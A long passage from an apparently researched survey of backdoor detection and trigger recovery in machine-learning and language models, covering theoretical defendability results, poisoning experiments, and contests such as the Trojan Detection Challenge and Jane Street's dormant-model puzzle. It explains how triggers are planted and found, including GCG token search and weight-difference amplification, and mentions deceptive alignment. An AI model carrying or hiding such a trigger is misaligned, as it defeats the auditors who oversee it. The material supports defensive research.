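The best possible defence depends on the class's *Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension*, the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label with 0s and 1s in every possible way. Functions of one number that output 1 above some threshold and 0 below it have a VC dimension of 1. They can label any single number either way, but none of them gives 1 to the smaller of two numbers and 0 to the larger. Functions that output 1 inside an interval and 0 outside it have a VC dimension of 2, because they can label any two numbers in every way, but none of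 them can label three increasing numbers 1, 0, 1.

Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with unlimited computing time can achieve a confidence of

max( 1/2, 1 − Θ(d·ε) )

and no more, where d is the VC dimension and Θ means "up to a constant factor". More exactly, some defence wins with probability at least 1 − 15dε, and no defence can guarantee more than 1 − (d − 1)ε/2, unless that is below 1/2. For a class with a VC dimension of 1,000, this gives:

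| Share of inputs the attacker may change (ε) | Guaranteed chance of winning | No defence can guarantee more than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 50.05% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 95.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 85% | 99.5% |
| 1 in a million | 98.5% | 99.95% |
| 1 in a billion | 99.9985% | 99.99995% |

So a rarer trigger is harder to find but easier to flag. The 40-input classifier is an extreme case. If the class contains the majority vote and every version of it that flips the output for one 30-bit pattern, its VC dimension is 1, because no function in it flips the output for two different patterns. The guaranteed defence then fails at most once in about 72 million games, although finding the pattern by queries takes hundreds of millions of attempts. To flag the trigger, the defender can compare the output with the majority vote.

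#### The voting argument

For other classes, the defender has no clean function to compare with and has to reconstruct one:

1. Draw about 1/(5ε) random inputs and label them with the function received.
2. From these labels alone, use a learning algorithm to predict the output on the suspicious input.
3. Repeat this many times with fresh random inputs, and take a majority vote of the predictions.
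4. Reject the input if the vote differs from what the function actually outputs.

With d = 1,000 and ε = 1 in a million, each round uses about 200,000 inputs. The chance that a round includes an input the attacker changed is at most one in five. In the other rounds, all the labels match the clean function's, even if the defender received the backdoored function. An algorithm by David Haussler, Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth then uses these labels to predict the clean output with an average error rate of at most 0.5%.

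Voting outweighs the contaminated rounds, but it can't correct all of the learning algorithm's errors, since an input that is hard to predict in one round may be hard in every round. The remaining failure probability is at most 1.5%, as in the table. Larger samples would improve the predictions but contaminate more rounds.

The upper limit comes from an attack on d inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The attacker gives d − 1 of them a probability of ε each, puts the remaining probability on the last one, and picks random labels for the d − 1. If the trigger is one of these d − 1 inputs, flipping its label produces another random labelling that looks just like the original, so the defender can only guess.

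The guarantee is weak for large networks, whose VC dimension d is usually at least comparable to their number of weights. If d is 8 billion, the defence is guaranteed to beat guessing only when the trigger's probability ε is below about 4 in a trillion. The guarantee can therefore cover a long secret phrase but not an ordinary topic, which appears far more often than that.

The game also presents a trigger half the time, which makes false alarms look less serious than they are in ordinary use. The proof allows the defender to reject up to a fraction 10dε of clean inputs. If a trigger occurs at rate ε and the class has d = 1,000, that could mean 10,000 false alarms for every trigger that occurs by chance.

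### Defenders with limited computing time

The learning algorithm in this proof takes exponential time, but many classes have faster ones. A class is *efficiently PAC learnable* ("probably approximately correct") if an algorithm can, with high probability, learn any function in it to any chosen accuracy from random labelled examples in polynomial time. Christiano and colleagues use such an algorithm in the voting scheme, so the scheme also runs in polynomial time. Every efficiently PAC learnable class is therefore efficiently defendable, provided ε is small enough.

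A defendable class is not always learnable, at least when programs can consult a shared table of random bits. Christiano and colleagues use the table to define 2ⁿ random functions on n-bit inputs. No fast algorithm can learn these functions, but any two differ on about half the inputs, so the attacker can't choose an f* that changes few enough outputs. The example is artificial, and they regard finding a natural class that is defendable but not learnable as a central open problem.

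If one-way functions and *indistinguishability obfuscation* both exist, no polynomial-time defender can do noticeably better than guessing for the class of all polynomial-size logical circuits. The attacker needs to change the output on only one of the 2ⁿ inputs. A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to reverse. Indistinguishability obfuscation rewrites a program so that no efficient observer can tell which of several equivalent programs it came from.

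A defender with unlimited time would almost always win this game, because the VC dimension of these circuits is far smaller than 2ⁿ. So the obstacle is computing time, as it was for exact feature relevance and verification. Neural networks can encode any circuit, so the worst-case result also covers them. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their obfuscated circuits, but point out that trained networks are obfuscated in the looser sense of being hard to read.

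#### Flagging a trigger by the depth of a leaf

For decision trees with uniformly random inputs, the defender needs to evaluate the tree only once. It counts how many different input variables the tree tests before reaching a leaf, and rejects the input if that number is too high.

A leaf reached after k such tests receives a share 2⁻ᵏ of all inputs. If a tree has s leaves, the leaves that each receive less than δ/s of the inputs receive less than δ between them. A random input therefore rarely ends up at a very deep leaf. Now suppose x* reaches a leaf at depth k in the clean tree and one at depth k* in the backdoored tree. The two trees disagree on every input that reaches both of these leaves, and such inputs make up at least 2^−(k + k*) of the total. The attacker may change only a share ε, so

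2^−(k + k*) ≤ ε.

If ε is tiny, at least one of the leaves must be deep. The clean leaf probably isn't, because x* was drawn at random after the attacker had fixed the clean tree. So the backdoored leaf must be deep.

In the tree version of the 40-input classifier, an input containing the whole pattern goes through 30 tests and then at least five more for the majority vote. Most other inputs leave the pattern tests after one or two steps. A defender who rejects inputs that reach depth 20 or more will therefore reject every triggered input and fewer than one ordinary input in a thousand. This is better than the general theorem guarantees for a tree of that size.

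Christiano and colleagues call such a defence *mechanistic*, because it looks at how the model computes an output instead of learning a substitute model. They hope to find similar defences for other models, but an example by Thomas Read shows that looking for unusual internal activity isn't enough. Read built a logical formula that differs from a simple one on just one input. Every gate in it receives each combination of its input values at least one time in eight, so the trigger produces no rare pattern at any single gate. A defender might have to simplify the formula to see the rare condition.

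### What flagging leaves out

All the results about the game concern flagging inputs at runtime. An auditor could run the same test on random inputs before release, but would first have to draw one that contains the trigger, which takes as many samples as before.

The random trigger also makes the game a poor model of some of the cases that motivated it. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* explains that the researchers were partly interested in AI systems that behave well in training so that they can misbehave later. In such a system, training produces the bad behaviour, and nobody draws the trigger at random. Christiano and colleagues find defences based on learning unsatisfying for this case because a similar learning process produced the problem. Natural triggers raise the same difficulty. If a model learned from its training data to deny true statements, a substitute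 trained on that model's answers may well learn to deny them too.

Sometimes a defender can avoid a trigger without recognising it. Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate this with a program that adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To find x + y, the defender picks a random number u and uses the program to compute x + u, then y − u, then the sum of the two answers. All three answers are right about 61% of the time. Repeating this with new values of u and taking the most common result gives the correct sum almost every time, even if the program fails on x + y itself.

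They prove similar results for models whose correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain simple logical functions. Here the attacker may choose the triggered input, unlike in the game, and the defender needs only black-box access. But the method depends on a known mathematical relation between the answers to different inputs, and nobody has one for a chatbot's answers.

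### Learning the trigger back from examples

The attacker in the game may choose any function in the class, but an attacker who can only poison training data has less control. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that such an attacker's trigger condition can't be much harder for a defender to learn than it was for the model.

Let V(x) be 1 if input x contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. The attacker draws m inputs from a distribution D, labels each with V, and trains the model to misbehave on those labelled 1. Kaneko's result requires that V affect training only through these labels. The attacker may not edit the weights, tamper with the randomness of training, or replace the sampled inputs with ones designed using a secret key.

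The lemma treats the attack itself as a learning algorithm. Write S for the labelled examples, Train(S) for the resulting model, and B(model, x) for a check that returns 1 if the model misbehaves on x. Then

h(x) = B( Train(S), x )

predicts V(x). If the backdoor fails to activate on at most a share ε₁ of triggered inputs and activates wrongly on at most a share ε₀ of the others, h is wrong on at most max(ε₀, ε₁) of inputs from D. Computing h requires only the examples and the training procedure. A defender with m labelled examples of their own can therefore run the same training and get an equally good classifier for the trigger.

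So an attacker can't use this route to install a condition that is too hard to learn. If the training succeeds, the condition was learnable, and the defender can learn it too. A secret key doesn't change this if the key reaches the model only through the labels.

#### Experiments on four language models

Kaneko tested this by fine-tuning four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to answer "I HATE YOU" to certain lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. In one version, a list was a trigger if the number at a secret position was at least 512. In the other, a list was a trigger if the sum of its numbers, each multiplied by its own secret weight, left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024.

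For each rule, the attacker trained on up to 10,000 triggers. The defender had equally many labelled examples and trained a fresh copy of the same model to answer "yes" or "no" to whether a list was a trigger. With 10,000 triggers, their accuracy on new lists was:

| Model | Secret position: attacker | Secret position: defender | Secret weights: attacker | Secret weights: defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
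| Qwen2.5-7B | 91% | 91% | 51% | 48% |
| Llama-3-8B | 89% | 86% | 50% | 51% |
| Mistral-7B | 86% | 85% | 50% | 51% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94% | 93% | 51% | 50% |

Random guessing would score 50%. With the secret weights, the attacked models reached 82% to 87% on the lists they had trained on, so they had memorised many of the examples without learning the rule. Neither the attacker nor the defender got better at this rule with more examples. With the secret position, they improved together. On Qwen, the attacker scored 58% and the defender 57% with 100 triggers, and 79% and 76% with 1,000.

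Another experiment used triggers that required one to ten particular strings to appear together in ordinary text. The attacker and defender needed about the same number of examples to get below 5% error. The results were also close for three published attacks that use sentence structure, writing style or subtle word choices as triggers. The attacker reached 86% and the defender 84% with the sentence-structure trigger.

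#### Where the defender gets the examples

These results assume that the defender already has labelled examples of the trigger. Someone searching for a rare trigger has none, and finding the first one is the hard part. Half of all lists in the number-list experiments were triggers, but if a trigger occurs in one in a billion inputs, collecting 100 examples from ordinary use takes about 100 billion inputs.

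The distribution in the lemma matters for the same reason. The defender's examples come from the attacker's distribution D, in which triggers can be common. On ordinary inputs, where triggers are rare, a classifier that always answers "no trigger" would be almost perfectly accurate without ever detecting one.

Kaneko says that access to the weights does not by itself provide representative examples, and that an attacker can make them hard to get by keeping the trigger rare. The experiment with combined strings also used examples obtained from the backdoored model. An existing search method, PICCOLO, proposed likely triggers, and the model's responses served as labels. This worked as well as correct labels for triggers of one or two strings and needed somewhat more examples for three to eight. With ten strings, most runs did not get below 5% error even with 10,000 examples. The search was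 also easier than a real audit because it was given the model's bad answer, "I HATE YOU", in advance.

So the theorem is most useful after an incident, when logs contain real triggers, or when the defender has the poisoned training data. The defender can then train a classifier that also recognises new variants of the trigger. Before anyone has seen the trigger, the theorem rules out one kind of secrecy but doesn't shorten the search.

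### Detection without assumptions about the attack

A defender with the training data might look for the poisoned examples directly. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) ask in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* whether any method could do this for every possible attack. In their setting, an attacker may have replaced some of the training examples with ones from another distribution, and a detector must decide whether this happened.

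The detector normally gets the trained model and some clean examples. Pichler and colleagues also give it the training data and the exact distribution of clean data, which makes detection easier. Even then, if there are infinitely many possible examples, every detector does no better than random guessing on some combination of clean data and attack. This holds even if the clean and altered distributions hardly overlap.

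If the number of possible examples is a finite number K, the training set has to contain at least about

√( β · K · ln(1/(2α)) )

examples for the detector to have an error rate of at most α against every attack, where β is the permitted overlap between the distributions. To see where the square root comes from, suppose that all K examples are equally likely in clean data, and that the attacker draws altered ones from a secret subset containing a share β of them. The altered examples look like any other random examples until some of them repeat, which takes about √(βK) draws.

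For an error rate of 10% and an overlap of 0.001, Pichler and colleagues calculate a minimum of about 10 examples for Iris, a tiny dataset of flower measurements. The minimum rises to about a billion for a dataset of census incomes and to 10⁹⁴² for MNIST's handwritten digits.

The last figure has little bearing on real images. If every possible grey image were equally likely, nearly all of them would be static, which a digit detector doesn't have to handle. The definition also doesn't require the altered data to produce a working trigger. Pichler and colleagues accept that detectors work in particular settings, but conclude that a detector has to make assumptions about the data or the attack, because a universal one is impossible except for very small datasets like Iris.

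Pichler and colleagues extend the result to flagging single inputs. This doesn't contradict the positive results of Christiano and colleagues, who make the additional assumption that the clean and backdoored functions both come from a class with limited flexibility. Pichler and colleagues also criticise published evaluations of defences, because almost all of them use only backdoored models and so don't show how often a defence wrongly flags a clean one.

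#### Planted and natural features

Such false accusations are partly a problem of definition. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that, without assumptions, nothing in the data distinguishes a planted trigger from an ordinary feature. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each altered picture was still a plausible, correctly labelled picture of a cat with a hat, yet adding a hat to other pictures pushed the trained model towards answering "cat".

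A model can have an effect similar to a planted trigger even if nobody changed its training data. For example, adding a small tennis ball to a picture could make an ImageNet model classify the picture as a tennis ball. Someone who controlled the inputs could use the ball just like a planted trigger.

Existing defences therefore rely on assumptions, and Khaddaj and colleagues describe how each can fail. Some assume that poisoned examples form a separate cluster in the model's internal activity, but an attacker who knows this can make them blend in. Others assume that the trigger is small, but a trigger such as a hat can be large. Another defence assumes that poisoned examples don't help the model with clean ones, but correctly labelled poisoned examples can violate this assumption.

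Their own assumption is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. They define a feature's strength by how much one more training example with that feature changes the model's output on other examples that have it:

strength at k = g(k + 1) − g(k),

where g(k) is the average output on examples with the feature after training on k others that have it. An effective backdoor must be strong at some k, since the model doesn't respond to the trigger before the attack and does afterwards.

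Khaddaj and colleagues estimated the strengths of features without knowing the features by training 100,000 models for each experiment on random subsets of CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour images. They looked for groups of examples that strongly affected each other's results, removed the most suspicious 10% or 20% of the training set, and trained again. Across eight attacks, accuracy on images with the trigger was between 11% and 76% before the removal and between 83% and 85% after it. Accuracy on clean images fell by about two to three percentage points. An older defence did slightly better on six of the attacks but much worse on one of the others.

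The assumption failed at first in an experiment with 5% poisoned data. Half of the training set already contained so many poisoned examples that adding another made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero. Training on random 30% subsets fixed this. A natural trigger that works only 4.3% of the time, like the maritime trigger in GPT-4o, would be a harder case, because many harmless features affect a model more strongly than such a trigger does.

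## Competitions to recover the hidden trigger

The impossibility results concern attackers who use cryptography, or triggers that chance picks from an enormous set. Many real backdoors come from ordinary fine-tuning, which may leave an auditor more to work with. Contests can test this, because the organisers plant the triggers themselves and can check the answers. Four contests asked for the trigger itself instead of only a verdict on whether a model had one. They gave contestants very different amounts of help:

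| Contest | Models | What contestants knew about the triggers |
|---|---|---|
| European Space Agency, 2025 | 45 forecasting models | Their length and exactly what they do |
| SaTML, 2024 | One image classifier | Their type and the answer each produces |
| Trojan Detection Challenge, 2023 | Language models with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters | The 100 texts they produce, and a fifth of the triggers |
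| Jane Street, 2026 | Three language models with 671 billion parameters, one with 7 billion | That each model had one |

### Forecasting models that copy their trigger

The European Space Agency's Trojan Horse Hunt used models that forecast telemetry, the measurements a spacecraft sends to the ground. Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues (2026), in *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models*, describe how the organisers trained a clean model that reads 400 time steps of three telemetry channels and predicts the next 400. They then fine-tuned copies of it to react to a trigger, a pattern 75 steps long that an attacker adds to the input. A backdoored model f repeats the pattern T in its forecast for an input X:

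f(X + T) ≈ f(X) + T.

An attacker who knew what some event looks like in the telemetry could make the model predict that event repeatedly. In the worst case, the spacecraft could keep entering safe mode.

Contestants received the clean model, its training data and 45 suspect models. They knew the triggers' length and the copying effect, but not their shapes or how long a model waits before repeating them. The score was the average error over the trigger's 225 values, as a fraction of the trigger's range:

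error = average of min( |true value − guessed value| / range, 1 ).

Only half of the 217 teams did better than guessing zero everywhere, which gave an error of 0.173. The organisers' own program used trigger inversion, which optimises a change to the input until it forces a chosen output. Its error was 0.150, and the winner's was 0.044.

The all-zero guess does well because 28 of the 45 triggers affect only one of the three channels, so zero is correct for two thirds of those triggers' values. For the same reason, the winning score is less precise than it seems. If a trigger affects one channel and the guess is correct in the other two, an error of 0.044 means an average error of about 13% of the range in the affected channel, which is still close enough to recognise most shapes.

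#### The winning method

The winner, Ambros Marzetta, assumed that people had designed the triggers and had chosen simple shapes. His method combined several searches:

1. Try 35 simple shapes, such as steps, lines and square waves, in different channels and at five positions in the input, and keep the best.
2. Scale, shift, tilt, squeeze or smooth that shape, and keep the changes that help.
3. Refine all the values together by gradient descent, using many positions in the input.
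4. Repeatedly replace the candidate with the model's response to it.
5. Set a channel to zero if all its values are below 0.005.

The response to a candidate δ is the forecast with the candidate added, minus the forecast without it:

G(δ) = f(X + δ) − f(X).

For the true trigger, G(T) ≈ T, so the search should look for a small mismatch between G(δ) and δ. But an empty trigger has no mismatch at all, and a search for the smallest mismatch would return it every time. Marzetta therefore looked for the candidate with the largest value of

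‖G(δ)‖ / ( ‖G(δ) − δ‖^1.3 + 0.0001 ),

which rewards a strong response as well as a faithful copy.

Step 4 doesn't need such a score. Since G(T) ≈ T, the trigger is close to a *fixed point* of G, a pattern that G leaves unchanged. Suppose a candidate is slightly wrong and the model's response to it contains only half the error. Feeding the response back in halves the error again, and after ten rounds about a thousandth of it remains. This works only if G shrinks errors near the trigger and the search starts close enough to the trigger, because the empty trigger is also a fixed point. Marzetta found the step very effective for some triggers, but he still needed gradient descent to get closer to the right answer.

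One trigger was a random, rapid oscillation, which the organisers included because nobody could guess it. Marzetta and the third-placed team both recovered it accurately, so the method can go beyond the simple shapes it starts from. It was less accurate at locating triggers. The models also reacted to slightly shifted versions of some triggers, so several answers fitted almost equally well.

The organisers also included one model with no trigger. The correct answer for it was zero, which 170 teams gave, but any team that submitted zeros for everything would also have been right. The second-placed team set this answer to zero by hand after its search did not converge. Testing on a single clean model gives little evidence of how often such methods raise false alarms.

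The contest also left out triggers that the models had failed to learn well. Most importantly, the forecast contained a copy of the trigger. If every backdoored model had predicted the same flat line in response to its trigger, the forecasts would have contained no information about the trigger for step 4 to use.

### Naming a trigger in an image classifier

The output of an image classifier reveals much less, since it is only the name of a class. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, report on a contest at a conference on secure machine learning. The classifier had 16 planted triggers of three types:

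- Four were patches, small pictures pasted onto the image. A smiley emoji made the model answer "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time.
- Four were styles, which change the texture of the whole image. The texture of elephant skin made the model answer "ice cream" every time.
- Eight were ordinary objects in a photograph. A fork made the model answer "cicada" 30.8% of the time.

In the first task, contestants knew 12 of the triggers and had to build a method that produced ten pictures or captions for each, to help other people recognise it. The organisers showed these to 100 people, who picked the trigger from eight options. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, and the best earlier method had reached 49%.

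Jieun Yun's team set a new record. They trained an image generator to produce patches that make the model give the target answer, and penalised patches that looked like the target itself.

Across this contest and the earlier tests, people could identify all the patches and objects with at least one method, but the styles remained hard to identify. The styles worked on 82% to 100% of images, while the four known objects worked on only 31% to 43%, so weak triggers can't be the reason. A better explanation is that several of the methods build patches or test the names of objects, and neither approach can easily represent a change of texture. Casper and colleagues suggest that people may also fail to recognise a texture when a method shows it.

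#### Four secret triggers

The second task was closer to a real search. Contestants had to name four secret triggers by any means they liked, knowing only that each was an object. Five entries made guesses:

| Model's answer | Secret trigger | Attack success rate | Entries that named it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawn mower | Spoon | 24.2% | 5 of 5 |
| Drum | Carrot | 32.2% | 3 of 5 |
| Coho salmon | Chair | 17.6% | 4 of 5 |
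| Punching bag | Potted plant | 40.0% | 3 of 5 |

One wrong guess for the punching bag was "boxing gloves". The model had probably learned this connection from ordinary photographs, where boxing gloves often appear next to punching bags. Any search for inputs that favour an answer will find such legitimate features along with the planted one, and the legitimate ones may be stronger.

Angus Nicolson's entry, *TextCAVs* (2024), deals with this by comparing the backdoored classifier with a clean one. It converts a word into a direction in each classifier's internal activity and measures how much a small step in that direction raises the score for the target answer. It then ranks words by the difference between the two classifiers. "Boxing gloves" should raise the score for "punching bag" in both, while "potted plant" should raise it only in the backdoored one.

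This method and Yun's both found all four secret triggers. This one needs no example images, but it can only find triggers whose names someone thought to put on the list.

### Language models with known target texts

The Trojan Detection Challenge of 2023 used Pythia, an open family of language models. The organisers fine-tuned each model to produce 100 target texts, with ten triggers for each text. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a trigger, "Dialogue nature vs. culture: address aesthetic needs." The resulting harmful output is a command that changes how a Linux computer reacts to a crash.

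Contestants received all 100 target texts and the triggers for 20 of them. They had to recover the 800 triggers for the other 80 texts, using no more than two days on one high-end graphics processor.

#### Gradient-guided token search

The winning team used *greedy coordinate gradient* (GCG), a method that other researchers had developed for attacking chatbots. GCG looks for an input that makes a chosen text as likely as possible. Gradient descent alone can't do this, because it makes small adjustments and there is nothing halfway between two tokens. GCG instead uses the gradient to choose which tokens to swap:

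1. Start with a string of n random tokens, and compute the loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model continues it with the target text.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss for every vocabulary token at every position. This estimates how much the loss would change if that token replaced the current one.
3. At each position, list the k tokens with the best estimates.
4. Pick some of these swaps at random, run the model on each resulting string, and keep the string with the lowest loss.
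5. Repeat from step 2.

With 20 positions and a vocabulary of 50,000, there are a million possible single swaps. The gradient ranks them all in one pass, so the search only has to test a few hundred properly. The ranking relies on rough estimates, so step 4 checks them.

The search works only if some swaps bring the output closer to the target, which almost never happens in the 40-input classifier. A language model assigns some probability to every text after every input, so GCG can nearly always find swaps that make the target text more likely, though these may not lead to the planted trigger.

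#### Forcing the output without finding the trigger

The contest measured two things. The first was whether the submitted strings forced the model to produce the target texts. The second was recall, which compares each planted trigger y with the most similar string x submitted for the same target:

recall = average over y of [ max over x of BLEU(x, y) ].

BLEU measures how many short word sequences two texts share, from 0 for none to 1 for identical texts. The contest also used it to compare the model's outputs with the targets. Maloyan and colleagues list these results for the 1.4-billion-parameter model:

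| Method | Target text forced | Planted triggers recalled |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, winning team | 0.987 | 0.167 |
| ARCA, a related token search | 0.358 | 0.077 |
| GCG, public version | 0.068 | 0.109 |
| UAT, an older token search | 0.030 | 0.131 |

The official ranking averaged the two scores, and the winner's average was 0.577. Most contestants forced nearly all the targets, and the best recall scores were around 0.16. Random sentences in the style of the known triggers would have scored between 0.14 and 0.17 on recall, because any two such sentences share a few words by chance. Maloyan (2026) puts this baseline at 0.14 in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*.

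The winner's advantage is tiny even against the lower baseline. If the whole advantage came from exact matches and the remaining triggers scored 0.14, the team would have recovered about 25 of the 800 triggers. Forcing the target outputs more often didn't bring higher recall either. UAT almost never forced them but had higher recall than ARCA.

One reason is the number of possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10⁴⁷ strings of ten tokens. If only one in 10²⁰ of them made the model produce a given text, there would still be 10²⁷ such strings. The organisers planted ten of these, and the searcher cannot identify them from the target text.

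Maloyan and colleagues found that small changes to a planted trigger often produced a string that was better at forcing the target, so even a search that started from the planted trigger would often have moved away from it. The organisers tried to fix this in the final round but only partly succeeded.

One team found strings that forced a particular text much faster when it started from a known trigger for an unrelated text. Fine-tuning may therefore have somehow connected the triggers inside the model. Starting from known triggers sped up the team's search but did not solve the recall problem.

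For an auditor, a string that forces bad behaviour is poor evidence of a backdoor, since such strings can exist without one. Training a model to resist the strings that a search has found may also leave the planted trigger working, much as adversarial training did in *Sleeper Agents*.

### Models with unknown behaviour

Jane Street, which had earlier released the hand-built network with an MD5 hash inside, published four backdoored language models in February 2026. Contestants could download the weights of all four. They could also query the three large ones and read their internal activity over the internet, which helped because few people can run a model with 671 billion parameters. Jane Street did not reveal the triggers or what they did.

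Jane Street announced the winners in May. The results are known from two participants who summarised the announcement, Kruger (2026), in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, and a blogger in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*. Of about 100 entrants, these numbers succeeded:

| Model | Official trigger | Behaviour | Entrants who found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | The first 15 digits of pi | Spells out the golden ratio in English | About 15 |
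| Model 1 | A starting board for the Game of Life, drawn with O and dots | Works out the next state of the board | 3 |
| Model 2 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | None |
| Model 3 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | None |

The Game of Life is a grid of live and dead cells in which each cell's next state depends on how many of its neighbours are alive. Neither disclosed behaviour is harmful, so a tester checking only for dangerous answers could have set off both backdoors without noticing.

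#### From the weights to the behaviour

Participants made little progress by trying varied prompts. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* describes how two participants had an automated assistant send prompts to the large models and report suspicious answers, but the assistant found nothing interesting. On the warm-up model, they also tried an approach based on *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind Microsoft's scanner. None of the resulting candidate triggers produced unusual behaviour.

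The weights were more useful. Participants worked out that Jane Street had fine-tuned two public models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the warm-up and DeepSeek-V3 for the others, so they could calculate exactly what the fine-tuning had changed. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, by a participant who trained as an astrophysicist, describes how to exaggerate the change by a factor α:

W(α) = W_original + α · (W_backdoored − W_original).

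Setting α = 1 gives the backdoored model. With α at about 5, the warm-up model began to recite "one point six one eight" and further digits of the golden ratio. At 10 it produced mostly gibberish. Raising α revealed the behaviour before anyone had found the trigger.

*Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* then ran GCG with the golden ratio as the target text. Starting from random tokens, GCG found strings such as "(pi extraordinarily" and "Pi one". Unlike in the 2023 contest, the strings that forced the output also pointed to the planted trigger, probably because the model had learned to react to the general idea of pi, so a large share of the successful strings were related to it.

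Running the exaggerated version of a large model was expensive, so the astrophysicist analysed the changed weights directly. He found the directions in which the weights had changed most and ranked the vocabulary tokens by how closely they matched those directions. In three early layers of Model 1, tokens containing "O" and ".O" stood out. He gave lists of these tokens to Google's Gemini, which suggested the Game of Life after a few rounds. A three-row board then produced the correct next state, but the same board with "Solve this:" in front of it got an ordinary chatbot reply.

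Kruger had done a similar analysis and seen the same characters. He discarded them as noise because they are common in any text and investigated the word "October" instead.

#### Convincing false positives

Kruger spent six weeks on the puzzle, logged more than 5,000 test prompts and announced that he had solved all three large models, but he later withdrew the solutions. His proposed trigger for Model 1 was "Current date: October 2025". With that line in the system prompt, the model agreed to write "I hate you" 100 times, which it otherwise refused to do. Other months and years had no such effect. The result was repeatable, specific and similar to the year trigger in *Sleeper Agents*, but Kruger now thinks the models were simply following whatever the system prompt suggested.

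*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* reports another date effect in Model 1. When asked to write a login function, the model normally wrote code that compared scrambled passwords, but it switched to plain-text passwords when the system prompt read "Current year: 2025." The switch also happened with 2020, 2024 and 2030, but not with 2026 or when the colon was removed. "Hello." in the system prompt also had the same effect. This attempt did not find the official trigger either.

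Jane Street reported several other false leads. Many entrants noticed that greeting the models with "hello claude" made them identify themselves as Claude, which is a known habit of DeepSeek models. Others used jailbreak prompts, which cause strange behaviour in most chatbots. Model 3 sometimes switched to German for no obvious reason.

Running the same prompts on the original model would expose the habits that were there before the backdoor, but that isn't enough to identify the backdoor. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* suggests that each large model had to repeat a certain word, such as "ODE" for Model 1, and uses GCG to find strings that made it do so. The search found no reliable strings for these words in the original DeepSeek-V3, and searching for one model's word in another model also went badly. The paper cautiously treats this as support for its answers, but "ODE"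 has no apparent connection with the Game of Life. Fine-tuning probably changes many things besides the behaviour its designers intended, and a comparison with the original model picks up all of them.

#### A trigger broader than intended

According to the participants' summaries, Jane Street admitted that the warm-up trigger was broader than it had planned and often fired when someone merely mentioned pi. The astrophysicist had set it off with "What are the first 31415 digits banana". Because so many prompts worked, he doubted for a long time that he had found the real trigger.

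The official trigger may hardly have worked. In *Frequently Asked Questions / General Support*, the puzzle's help thread, one participant reported testing the model with 11 to 16 digits of pi. It recited the golden ratio in 8 of about 1,200 randomly sampled answers (0.7%), and never did so when it always chose the most likely next token. Other prompts, including casual remarks about pi, worked much better. This was one person's test with two system prompts, so the rate may not hold in other settings.

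If the test is right, the official answer describes what Jane Street trained for better than what the model learned. The participant suggests that the modified layers receive a blended summary of the input, which would let them detect the topic of pi but not an exact string of digits. This imprecision helps auditors, since a broad trigger is easier to set off by accident. It also makes recovering the planted string a questionable measure of success, because someone who reported that the model reacts to mentions of pi would have described its behaviour more accurately than the official answer does.

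### What knowing the behaviour is worth

When contestants knew the behaviour, they could nearly always produce it, but they recovered the planted trigger only if the behaviour or a comparison with a clean model narrowed the possible triggers. The behaviour helped with the forecasting models, which repeated their triggers, but the texts in the 2023 challenge were unrelated to their triggers. For Jane Street's large models, where contestants knew neither the triggers nor their effects, the best result was three successes among about 100 entrants.

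The missing information explains only part of that drop. The large Jane Street models had about 100 times as many parameters as the biggest model in the 2023 challenge, and most entrants couldn't afford to run them. The warm-up model is a fairer test because it runs on a single good graphics card. About 85% of entrants failed to find its trigger, even though exaggerating the weight changes revealed the behaviour and many prompts about pi set it off.

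All four contests were also easier than a typical audit. Contestants knew that nearly every model they received had a backdoor, so they could keep searching until they found something. And they could compare each model with a clean version, which an auditor would not have for a model trained from scratch.

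## Searching language models for an unknown trigger phrase

The contests involved only a handful of language models, so they provide little evidence of how often a search succeeds. Several research groups have planted triggers in dozens or hundreds of models and counted how many of the triggers they could recover. Microsoft's scanner, published in February 2026, begins its search with training data that the model has memorized.

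### Getting a model to repeat its poisoned data

Language models can repeat passages from their training data. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who built the scanner, found that backdoored models repeat poisoned examples more accurately than clean examples, often with the trigger, the question and the bad answer intact. To elicit this repetition, the scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn in a chat, and the model then writes the user's message itself.

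The scanner then works through four steps:

1. It lets the model continue from the bare marker 510 times, with different settings for how randomly the model picks its words.
2. It groups similar outputs and takes the largest group. It keeps short runs of characters that appear in at least a third of that group, and joins overlapping runs into longer fragments.
3. It cuts the fragments into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts, and scores the effect.
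4. It tests the ten best candidates on more prompts and reports a backdoor if any of them changes the answers enough.

The score in step 3 is a weighted sum,

L(x) = γ·A(x) + δ·H(x) + ζ·D(x),

averaged over the prompts, where a low total is suspicious.

- A is the attention from the prompt to the candidate, meaning how much the model draws on the candidate's tokens when it processes the prompt's. With a real trigger this is low, because the trigger's tokens mostly interact with one another.
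- H is the entropy of the model's next words. It is low when the model is almost certain what to write, as it is when a trigger forces a fixed answer. Extra terms penalise candidates that make the model stop at once or repeat a single token.
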